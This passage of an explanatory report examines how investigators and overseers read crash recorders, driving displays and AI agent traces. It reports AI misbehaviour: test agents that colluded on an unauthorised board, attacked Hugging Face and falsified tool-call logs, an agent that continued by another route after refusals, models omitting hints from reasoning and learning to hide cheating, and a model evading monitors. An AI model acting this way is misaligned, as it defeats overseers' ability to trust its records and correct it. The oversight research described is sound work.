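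Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September 2026, the plaintiffs responded that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Curley (2026) reported that the appeal was still pending and that Tesla was again urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness had caused the crash.

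### What standard recorders keep

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves data from the few seconds around a crash. US rules do not require manufacturers to install one, but any recorder they do install must save certain data, including the car's speed, the position of the accelerator or throttle, whether the brake was on, seat belt use and when the airbags fired. For years the rules required only five seconds of data from before the crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted a rule that raises this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second for future cars.

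These recorders avoid some of the trouble in Benavides. A recorder must lock its data after an airbag deployment so that later events cannot overwrite it. Manufacturers must ensure that a tool for reading the required data can be bought, so an investigator does not need the company's cooperation. A 2015 federal law also makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee.

The recorder's basic list covers what the driver and the car did, but not what the software detected. In Key Largo, it would have shown a car travelling at 62 mph with a foot on the accelerator and nobody braking. That record is accurate and matches Tesla's account of the crash, but it leaves out the detections, the planned path and the map restriction, which the plaintiffs needed to make their case. Recording the same few quantities more often would not have supplied that information.

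UN Regulation No. 157, which came into force in 2021, covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, which let a car drive itself part of the time. It requires these cars to have a "data storage system for automated driving", which records when the automated system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre, and when the driver overrides it. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second. The main purpose of the records is to establish whether the system or the person was driving.

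The regulation did not apply to McGee's car because its Autopilot was a driver-assistance system. A recorder of this kind would have shown when Autopilot was on and whether it had prompted McGee to take over. But it does not list detected objects, so investigators could not have used it to reconstruct how the car's software interpreted the Tahoe. A resolution of one second would also be too coarse, since the car detected the vehicle and the pedestrian only about 0.6 seconds apart.

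In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously record its sensor data and the relevant parts of its internal state. Without such a record, they said, investigators could not find out why a robot had caused an accident, and so could not hold anybody accountable for it. In 2022 they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots.

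Would an ethical black box have helped in Key Largo? It would have saved much of the information that the event data recorder leaves out, but Tesla's snapshot had already saved a good deal of it. The trouble was that the only usable copy belonged to the company that the family was suing. The aviation comparison is more useful here than the recording itself, because after an air crash an independent agency takes charge of the recorder and reads it. A robot's black box would need similar arrangements for custody and a published data format, or its contents could go missing in just the same way. (The EU's AI Act has its own rules on keeping logs.)

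Winfield and Jirotka's proposal also works better for some machines than for others. On a robot like R5, a record of which goal was active at each moment would explain most of what the robot did. If a car is driven by one large neural network, saving the network's internal state would let the manufacturer re-run and test it, but an investigator could not read the reason for the car's actions directly from that state. Cummings found the same difficulty with a much older system.

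### Relying on the manufacturer to decode

Investigators often need the manufacturer's help to interpret the data they have. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. No commercial tool could read the relevant data, so the NTSB had to rely on Tesla to convert it into ordinary units with Tesla's own software. In its 2017 report, the agency asked for standard data on automated driving systems in a standard format. It also relied on Uber for the data and playback in the Tempe investigation.

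This arrangement can work well when the company cooperates, as the detailed Tempe timeline shows. The company's engineers know the system best, and an outsider who decodes a log alone could easily misread a field. But the NTSB has legal powers and technical staff, whereas a family that sues has to get the data through the courts, and its expert may have to work out a format that the company's engineers already know. In Benavides, the plaintiffs complained that some of the data Tesla did hand over was unsearchable and unusable.

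The manufacturer also gets to describe the data first. Marquette University Law School describes a 2026 crash in which a Tesla Model 3 ran off a road and into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was inside. The local police and NHTSA opened investigations. Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, posted on X that the car had been going 73 mph and that the driver had pressed the accelerator "all the way to 100%". Those figures may well be right, and if so they matter a great deal, but they cover only speed and pedal position, which also favoured Tesla's account in Key Largo. The post didn't show whether the car had detected the house or the edge of the road, and outsiders had no log to check it against.

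### The Cruise video

People can watch a complete video of a crash and still be badly informed about it. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) beneath it. An engineering review by the consultancy Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over.

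Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, the staff planned to play the full video and rely on it to show what had happened. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. The staff did not tell the officials that the car had moved again and dragged the woman, although Cruise already knew.

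California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had seen footage only up to the first stop, while Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel largely accepted that staff had tried to show all of it, and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators rather than a plan to deceive them. But the staff had left the officials to discover the most important fact themselves. People who expect to see a collision naturally watch the moments before the impact, and may relax once the car has stopped. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study also tended to miss failures that nobody had pointed out.

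The officials could not have learned from the video alone why the car moved a second time. The footage shows the car pulling over with a person underneath it, but not that it did so because its software had labeled the crash a "side impact". The officials would also have needed that label, the rule that followed from it, and somebody willing to explain both.

The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports to NHTSA. It separately admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, which described the impact but left out the dragging, and paid a $500,000 fine.

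## Logs and reasoning text of AI agents

Most of an AI agent's log is in ordinary English, so readers seldom need the kind of help that officials needed to understand the label "side impact" in Cruise's video. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes what to do next, a program carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as more text. People use agents to search the web, edit files, send email and write software. Engineers call the running record of a job a trace, and it serves as the agent's debug display.

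A trace can contain five kinds of text. Instructions include the user's request and the developer's standing rules, which the user may never see. Reasoning text is the working that the model writes out before it acts. Tool calls are commands to other software, such as a browser or a mail program, and results are what that software sends back. When several agents share a job, the trace also contains their messages to one another.

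A program normally records the tool calls and results, whereas the model writes the reasoning text and the messages. The two kinds of text can look much the same on screen. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

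### An invented trace with an error in it

In the invented trace below, a charity has asked an agent to thank its donors.

| Line | Kind of text | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Thank everyone who donated in 2025. Leave out anybody who has asked us not to write. |
| 2 | Reasoning text | I need the 2025 donors, minus the people who opted out. |
| 3 | Tool call | Open the donor list and keep the rows for 2025 |
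| 4 | Result | 212 rows. First row: R. Okafor, £40, no contact: Y |
| 5 | Reasoning text | There is a "no contact" column, so I can use it to remove the opt-outs. |
| 6 | Tool call | Delete every row where "no contact" is "yes" |
| 7 | Result | 0 rows deleted, 212 rows remain |
| 8 | Reasoning text | Nobody from 2025 has opted out. The list is ready. |
| 9 | Message to the mailing agent | Opt-outs checked. Please send the thank-you letter to these 212 people. |
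| 10 | Tool call by the mailing agent | Send letter to 212 addresses (waiting for a person's approval) |

The charity's list marks opt-outs with "Y", but the agent searched for "yes" and so removed nobody. R. Okafor, who asked the charity not to write, is about to get a letter.

Both results after the search are accurate, and each line follows sensibly from the one before. A reader can find the mistake only by comparing line 6 with line 4, and nothing in the trace prompts that comparison. A careful reader might stop at the zero in line 7 and wonder whether 212 donors could include no opt-outs. But an explanation follows immediately in line 8, and line 9 restates it as an assurance. In a real trace, hundreds of lines may separate the two that a reader needs to compare.

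A newcomer to Dreamview at least knows that an orange patch means something they haven't learned, but the donor trace has no unfamiliar symbol to prompt a question. Readers probably also interpret the trace as if a human colleague had written it. A colleague who wrote "Opt-outs checked" would normally have looked at some names, and would have noticed the Y beside the first one.

### Whether reasoning text gives the causes

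In an AI agent's reasoning text, one line can look like the reason for the next. Anyone who can run the model can test this by deleting the earlier line, keeping everything else, and having the model write the later line again. If the later line comes out the same, the model can produce it without the earlier one. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) ran this test and then asked people to guess the results.

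The researchers used 15 school-level maths problems that two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solved correctly every time. They removed earlier sentences from the reasoning text one at a time and had the model rewrite a later "target" sentence with randomness switched off. Another language model judged whether the meaning had changed. The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, then answered 50 questions. Each question offered four earlier sentences, exactly one of which changed the target when removed. Participants also saw how the changed version began.

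Participants chose the right sentence 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. None reached 50 percent. Technical education, frequent use of AI and extra time on a question made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40 percent of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42). Participants scored 38 percent on DeepSeek-R1's text and 21 percent on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing.

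In one problem, a runner does 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence gives that distance. Most readers would presumably connect it to an earlier sentence that gives the same distance, but the sentence that mattered was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step.

The example also shows a weakness in the test. Deleting a sentence cannot reveal its influence when the same information is available elsewhere, and here the deleted sentence repeated a distance already stated in the problem. A change in the next sentence also may not change the final answer. The study is therefore good evidence that people cannot tell how reasoning text came about, but weaker evidence that they would misjudge why a model gave a particular answer.

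In a 2025 experiment at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning text mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. In the rest, the text argued for the answer without mentioning the hint. A driving display has the same faithfulness problem when it shows boxes that the planner does not use, but here the omission is inside a fluent argument. Even a skilled reader could not recover the hint from the text. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

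### Looking for errors in a finished trace

For many everyday jobs, an overseer cares more about whether the agent's result is right than why the agent did something. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who were somewhat familiar with agents.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong figure. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

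In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They gave the correct verdict on 39 percent of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and on 65 percent when they had a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with its own tasks, which may account for part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, as the donor trace does. Participants took six to nine minutes on average to judge an answer, including the time spent thinking aloud.

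The third study added the checklist to the trace itself and compared this version with the ordinary trace. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent. But judging by the published figures, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version, and the whole gain came from accepting two more right answers. With the checklist, they took an average of 230 seconds to catch an error, down from 271. When they missed one, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6, though with only 11 missed errors in each condition, the size of that rise is very uncertain. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside requirements raised confidence. They had based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly described as met still got one.

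Traces from several agents are slower to read. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) reports that people debugging a team of agents spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading messages before they tried a change. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of agents on three real experiments and detected 12, 12 and 26 percent of the errors that one group of agents introduced. Other agents caught many of the rest. The researchers inferred these corrections from the event record, so the count probably leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

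### Approving an agent's next step

Many agents pause before a risky action and ask a person for permission. In the donor trace, the person would see line 10, a request to send 212 letters, which is what the charity wanted. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests like this one and others that were plainly forbidden. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and had each decide on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

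| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

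Showing people more information helped a good deal, but it is unclear whether reorganising it also helped. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the consequence view, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two screens.

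Even at best, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a study where half the requests were unsafe. In ordinary use, unsafe requests should be much rarer, and people who have clicked "allow" on fifty harmless ones will probably check the next less carefully. Few users would also take the time to read full logs. At 38.6 seconds each, a hundred approvals would take more than an hour.

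*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who switched off approval prompts after facing hundreds in a session. The researchers examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31 cases, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do to the user's files.

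Asking people for approval less often may not make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved or refused each action individually. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

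The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but more of the excessive actions went through, about 60 percent compared with 40 percent. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of these actions were sent back to them for a decision. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules. Yan compared complete designs, so the study cannot show why approval was more common. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that they had already dealt with the danger.

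An approval is also poor evidence of what somebody wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as a preference that software can apply in future. Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent either. After one practitioner turned down several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

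### The Hugging Face record

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done and why.

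OpenAI gave them the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word). If each transcript had held one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed more than 30 years to read them all. At ten seconds each, the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files would have taken 175 hours.

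The messages were numerous and hard to read. Agents often wrote them in capitals with underscores between the words, and used their own terms. For example, an agent called itself "poisoned" if it had seen an answer in a way that it expected would disqualify it. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects until they learned, on their third visit to OpenAI, that it was an agent's name.

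The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to other AI agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched the transcripts, sorted the messages and selected passages for people to inspect. Their reports ran to well over a thousand pages, were often hard to follow and did not always highlight what mattered. The investigators made spot checks. For instance, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one, to estimate how much of the activity their transcripts covered. But METR acknowledges that the team often had to defer to the agents.

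The software made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was summarising. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated it. A person who read only these summaries would have seen a conclusion without the evidence for it, like the mailing agent in the donor trace.

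GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack. METR did not find the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed. A different company's model might have had different blind spots, but its analysis would still have needed checking.

Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, so the recorded command was not the one that had run. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but successful larger-scale tampering might have left no visible sign. Investigators of the Tempe and Key Largo crashes had to worry about missing or misread data, but not about a car that had rewritten its own log. Hossain and colleagues' approval screen depends on a recorder that an attacker cannot alter, and the July transcripts show that this assumption can fail.

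OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could examine. It set the dates, agreed the seven questions in advance, supplied the data and could redact anything that was not public. METR could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its estimate. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes, and it describes the company as forthcoming. It also admits that wanting AI companies to invite outsiders again affected some of its editorial decisions. As with Tesla's snapshot, where much depended on the company's search of its own servers, the public has to trust the company's selection of data. Readers of the METR report must also trust an AI model's reading of that data, which three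 people could only sample.

### When reasoning text becomes harder to monitor

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Its documentation reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning text. The monitor is usually another AI model, so the result does not directly measure how well a person would do.

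OpenAI concluded that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly tests that instructed the model to do so. The company found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and thought the risk might largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reported that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but if the monitors have become weaker, outsiders are less able to confirm that improvement.

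Fortune (2026) reports that some researchers were alarmed by Astra's "looped" design, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly and so allows more computation between one written word and the next. They worried more that other companies would take the technique further, until no readable steps remained, than that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

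Pachocki had already backed the argument for keeping reasoning readable. As Gizmodo notes, he and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called reasoning text a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. In that paper, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that on hard enough tasks a model has to use the text as working memory, so at least some of the real computation must pass through it. That fits OpenAI's finding that evasion seemed mostly limited to easier tasks. A person may still not understand the text, as Levy and colleagues' participants show, but a monitor can search it for a stated intention without following every step.

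The July incident supports keeping the text too. Tool calls alone would have shown that agents attacked Hugging Face, but they would have revealed much less about the agents' purpose, which someone trying to prevent a repeat would need to know. From the reasoning text and messages, METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI's test scored them and cared less about stealing the answers.

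The fragility comes partly from training. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning text revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. A company that trains its models to produce reassuring reasoning text could therefore make that text a less accurate record of their intentions. METR understands that OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning text.

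Reasoning text gives an overseer better grounds for stopping an agent than for letting it continue. A stated plan to cheat deserves investigation even if the text describes the model's computation imperfectly. Sensible reasoning is much weaker evidence that an agent should continue, because a model can leave out what influenced it or be wrong, as in the donor trace. The evidence in that trace was in the tool calls and results, and the reasoning text obscured it. In the July transcripts, the tool calls were sometimes false, while the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it.

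## Designing readable displays and testing them

An approval screen for the donor trace could show R. Okafor's row, with its "Y" under "no contact", beside the "send" button and keep the rest of the trace behind a link. A designer can work out most displays by listing the facts that would change the reader's decision and making them hard to miss.

The table applies this method to four readers of driving displays. Its entries are untested proposals drawn from the cases described earlier.

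| Reader and decision | What the display must show | Wording that might help | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety operator: brake now? | Anyone near the car's path whom the car has no plan to avoid; any object whose label keeps changing | "Not yielding", next to the cyclist | Tracking numbers, lane centre lines, distant objects |
| Remote assistant: may the car pass this bus? | Video that starts before the car stopped; what the car has detected so far | "Are the bus's red lights flashing or its stop arms out? If unsure, keep waiting." | Predicted paths of uninvolved traffic |
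| Rider: call for help? | Why the car has stopped, what it will do next, how to reach a person | "Waiting for people to cross" | Laser points, scores, rejected paths |
| Juror: should the car have acted sooner? | The time and distance of each detection; what the car planned; what it then did | "Planned path" and "path driven", in different line styles | Nothing that either side relies on |

The operator's display concentrates on what the windscreen cannot show, while a juror has time for far more detail. (One engineering standard also sets separate transparency levels for different groups of readers.)

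A designer can safely hide a layer only if nothing that might appear in it would change the reader's decision. An operator doesn't need to see a message delay of a few hundredths of a second, but a delay of two seconds means the picture is out of date. The display can hide the delay until it gets that long, and should then show a plain warning. The display also has to show when somebody has switched a layer off. Otherwise, as in Dreamview, a reader who sees no pedestrian on the screen can't tell whether the system failed to detect one or the layer is off.

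Ordinary words, such as "fault" in Tempe and "warned" in Key Largo, need as much care as symbols. Colours alone cannot convey much, because engineers have no agreed colour scheme. In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) searched 157 papers on software that assigns every pixel of a road image to a class such as "vehicle". The 50 papers that included an example picture did not share a colour scheme.

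### What passenger displays leave out

Waymo's designers removed much of the engineers' view before showing it to riders, aiming for what Powell called a "lean back experience". They simplified the buildings and vehicles. They also muted the colours because a brighter palette felt "in your face", Powell told Google Design. They underlined cyclists in blue and pedestrians in white to show that the car could tell them apart. The car played a sound only when riders needed an explanation or had to do something, such as when it braked suddenly for something they couldn't see.

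Drive.ai's designers also began with an engineering screen and gave it more natural colours. But they kept a camera picture, with the detected cars and people tinted, above a picture of the lidar data. A rider could match the two, and could in principle notice a pedestrian the software had missed, who would appear in the camera picture without a tint. Waymo's early screen drew only what the software had found, so riders had to look out of the window to see what it had missed.

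The designers have a good case for simplicity. Riders in a driverless car don't have to drive, and most of the sensor data would not help them decide anything. Some of it would mislead them, as the half-drawn vehicles probably would have, and a rider who wrongly concludes that the car is failing might get out in traffic.

The safety objection to simple displays is that they can reassure people even when the car is unreliable. Designers who remove whatever makes riders doubt the technology will also remove some signs of real failure. This matters much more in a car with Level 2 driver assistance, where the person watching the display must also supervise the car. A simple screen is reasonable for a rider in a driverless car, provided it changes plainly when something is wrong, but a Level 2 driver needs to see uncertainty, even if that makes the car less pleasant to own.

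### Trust and understanding

Trust is a willingness to rely on a system, while understanding is the ability to say correctly what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Many studies of displays measure both with ratings, which makes the two easy to confuse. Someone who strongly agrees with "I was able to understand why things happened" is reporting a feeling, and may still be wrong about the reasons.

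In their 2021 study, Colley and colleagues coloured the objects that an automated car had detected, either on a tablet or as if on the windscreen. In the first of two experiments, 32 participants watched five versions of a 50-second simulated drive. They rated their own situation awareness at 19.6 on average when people, vehicles and signs were all coloured on the windscreen, compared with 16.3 without colouring. Trust rose from 4.3 to 5.2, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. One question, about how far away the car could detect things, had a right answer. The display made no significant difference to the answers, but participants' estimates were already close on average, so there was little room to improve.

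In the second experiment, 41 people watched a real drive through the German city of Ulm with and without colours generated by an actual neural network. The colours flickered when the network's classifications were uncertain, and the researchers deliberately left the flicker in. Self-rated awareness rose from 16.6 to 21.0 with the colours, while trust stayed almost the same (3.31 and 3.32). One participant wrote that the colours "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works". But on average people rated the car's recognition higher when they saw the colours, so the flicker apparently did not put many of them off.

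The same group then added the later stages of the software. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, showed 216 people a video of a real drive, divided into eight groups that covered every combination of detections, predictions and the car's planned path. All the measures were ratings. None of the layers affected how understandable people found the car. Those who saw the planned path trusted the car less, at 3.11 out of 5 compared with 3.54. (A later paper from the group describes this result as an increase in trust, but the 2022 figures show a decrease.)

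Predictions fared worst. People who saw them reported more mental effort, 12.4 on a 20-point scale compared with 9.9, and more clutter. They also agreed less that the car "recognizes all pedestrians" perfectly in every situation, at 4.5 out of 7 compared with 5.7. No current system does that, so their lower confidence was more accurate. The researchers interpret the higher ratings from people who didn't see predictions as a sign of overtrust. But people who saw predictions also rated the steering slightly lower, although the car steered identically in every version. Some of them may have disliked the busy screen and rated everything lower as a result.

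If honest predictions lower trust, a designer who wants to raise trust has a reason to remove them, and software can now make that choice automatically. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tested an optimiser that adjusts 16 display settings, including which layers appear, according to each person's ratings. For participants whose displays it kept adjusting over three days, trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 and self-rated predictability from 4.1 to 4.7. None of the study's 74 participants had to predict what the car would do. The researchers acknowledge that they measured no objective outcomes and that the adjusted designs could affect how people monitor the car.

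Trust can also fall while the driving stays the same. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which a car explained its actions accurately, with some errors, or with many. As the errors increased, people's preference for relying on the car fell from 3.65 to 2.43 and then 1.60 on a ten-point scale, and they also judged its driving to be worse. Their reaction makes some sense, since a wrong explanation may mean the car misperceived something. But people who judge driving by the explanations could also come to trust a system that drives badly and explains itself smoothly.

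### Speech, touch and augmented reality

Some observers can't look at a screen, so researchers have tried conveying a robot's internal state in other ways. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had a robot announce its behaviours aloud as its planner selected them. The speech significantly improved people's understanding of the robot, by about as much as a visual display did. In his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, Wortham reports that watching a talking robot on video made people much more confident that they understood it, but average accuracy did not exceed 59 percent in any of his experiments, spoken or visual. He suggests that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones.

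Speech is also slow. At 150 words a minute, "Not yielding to the cyclist on your left" takes about 3 seconds to say. An operator who may have to brake at once needs a tone or a single word instead.

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, compared spoken and on-screen feedback, each in a brief and a detailed version. Twenty-five people used a joystick to steer a robot arm that guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The brief versions gave only the robot's best guess, as a box around one object or a spoken name. The detailed versions added other candidates and confidence scores. All four versions increased the share of time the robot's guess was right, because people could see or hear a wrong guess and correct it. The four did not differ significantly, so the best guess alone was enough.

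That measure is objective, but it measures coordination. Participants only rated their own understanding, and they rated the screen higher than speech. Trust rose significantly only with the single-box version, in the more cluttered of two tasks. In the simpler task, 52 percent liked the detailed screen best, but only 16 percent did in the cluttered one. Participants also knew which object they wanted, so they could check the robot's guess immediately. An operator watching a car doesn't know the right answer in advance, and may need the confidence scores that these participants could do without.

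Touch may work well for warnings. In *Buzz Buzz* (2026), people played a video game in a self-driving car while vibrations signalled what lay ahead, such as an accident or a closed road. The vibrations helped them identify all but one of the situations. They helped less consistently with questions about details, and they helped people understand what would happen next only for the closed road.

Augmented reality draws information over the real scene, so people can read it without looking away. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, tested whether this helps people notice more. Thirty people followed a four-legged robot's directions around a cluttered room, as if searching a collapsed building. Some wore augmented-reality glasses and others used a phone map with the same information. The researchers interrupted the task three times to ask about the robot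 and hazards, such as a remote-controlled car and an overhead obstacle.

People with the glasses were better at noticing the robot's current state, but no better at interpreting it or predicting what it would do. They were also no more aware of their surroundings. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they spent less time looking at the map but used the saved time to look at the graphics in the glasses, not the room. In the 2021 driving experiments, people had rated their own awareness higher with windscreen graphics. The tasks are very different, but nobody checked there whether the viewers had missed anything on the street.

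### A test of readability

A company that wants to give newly hired operators a simplified version of Dreamview should test it on people like those it will hire, because its own engineers already know what the green band means. It should randomly assign participants to watch recorded drives either with the display or with the road view alone. Without the second group, the company cannot tell whether people learned something from the display or worked it out from the traffic. To compare two designs, it should put the same information in both, as Qu and colleagues did. Otherwise a better score might come from the extra information rather than the design.

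The questions should cover the car's goal (what is it trying to do?), the cause of its behaviour (why is it slowing?) and its next action (where will it be in three seconds?). Testers can find the answers about the goal and the next action in the log. The cause is harder to establish, especially in a learned system, but they can delete a pedestrian from the recorded scene and run the planner again. If the car no longer slows, the pedestrian mattered. The car may still slow if it had a second sufficient reason, such as a red light, so the testers should choose scenes with only one. Some questions should have "the display does not show this" as the right answer, because the participants in Xuan and colleagues' study so rarely chose it.

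Many of the scenes must show the system making mistakes. The display might omit a pedestrian who is plainly on the street, a label might keep changing, or the planned path might cross a cyclist's. The testers should not tell readers how many such scenes to expect. Two people should mark the written answers independently, without knowing which readers saw the display. The results should include both the average score and the share of readers who reached a set standard, since each operator will oversee the car alone.

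If training comes with the display, the company should test people again some weeks later on new scenes, because a test on the last day of a course mainly shows that they paid attention. The company should also retest them after a software update that changes the display or the car's rules.

A questionnaire at the end of a drive depends on memory, and people can fill gaps in it with what they learned later. Endsley's method avoids much of this problem by having researchers stop a simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask questions at each of her three levels. If they stop as a cyclist approaches from a side street, they might ask which road users were near the car, whether the car had decided to give way, and what would happen next. They then compare the answers with the simulation's record. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*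 (2025), 66 people supervised unmanned ground vehicles, and each trial stopped five times for such questions.

The Colley studies of 2021 and 2022 used the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a self-rating questionnaire. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) cites a direct comparison in which freeze-and-ask captured what people knew, while SART was closer to how confident they felt, but it notes that freezing is impractical when trials are short. People who expect questions may also watch more carefully than they would at work, and a frozen scene cannot show whether they would have braked in time. The method also needs many answers, and Endsley recommends asking each question at least 30 times across an experiment. *Buzz Buzz* reached 30 to 80 but suggests that even this may have been too few to show some of the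 effects.

### Hits and false alarms

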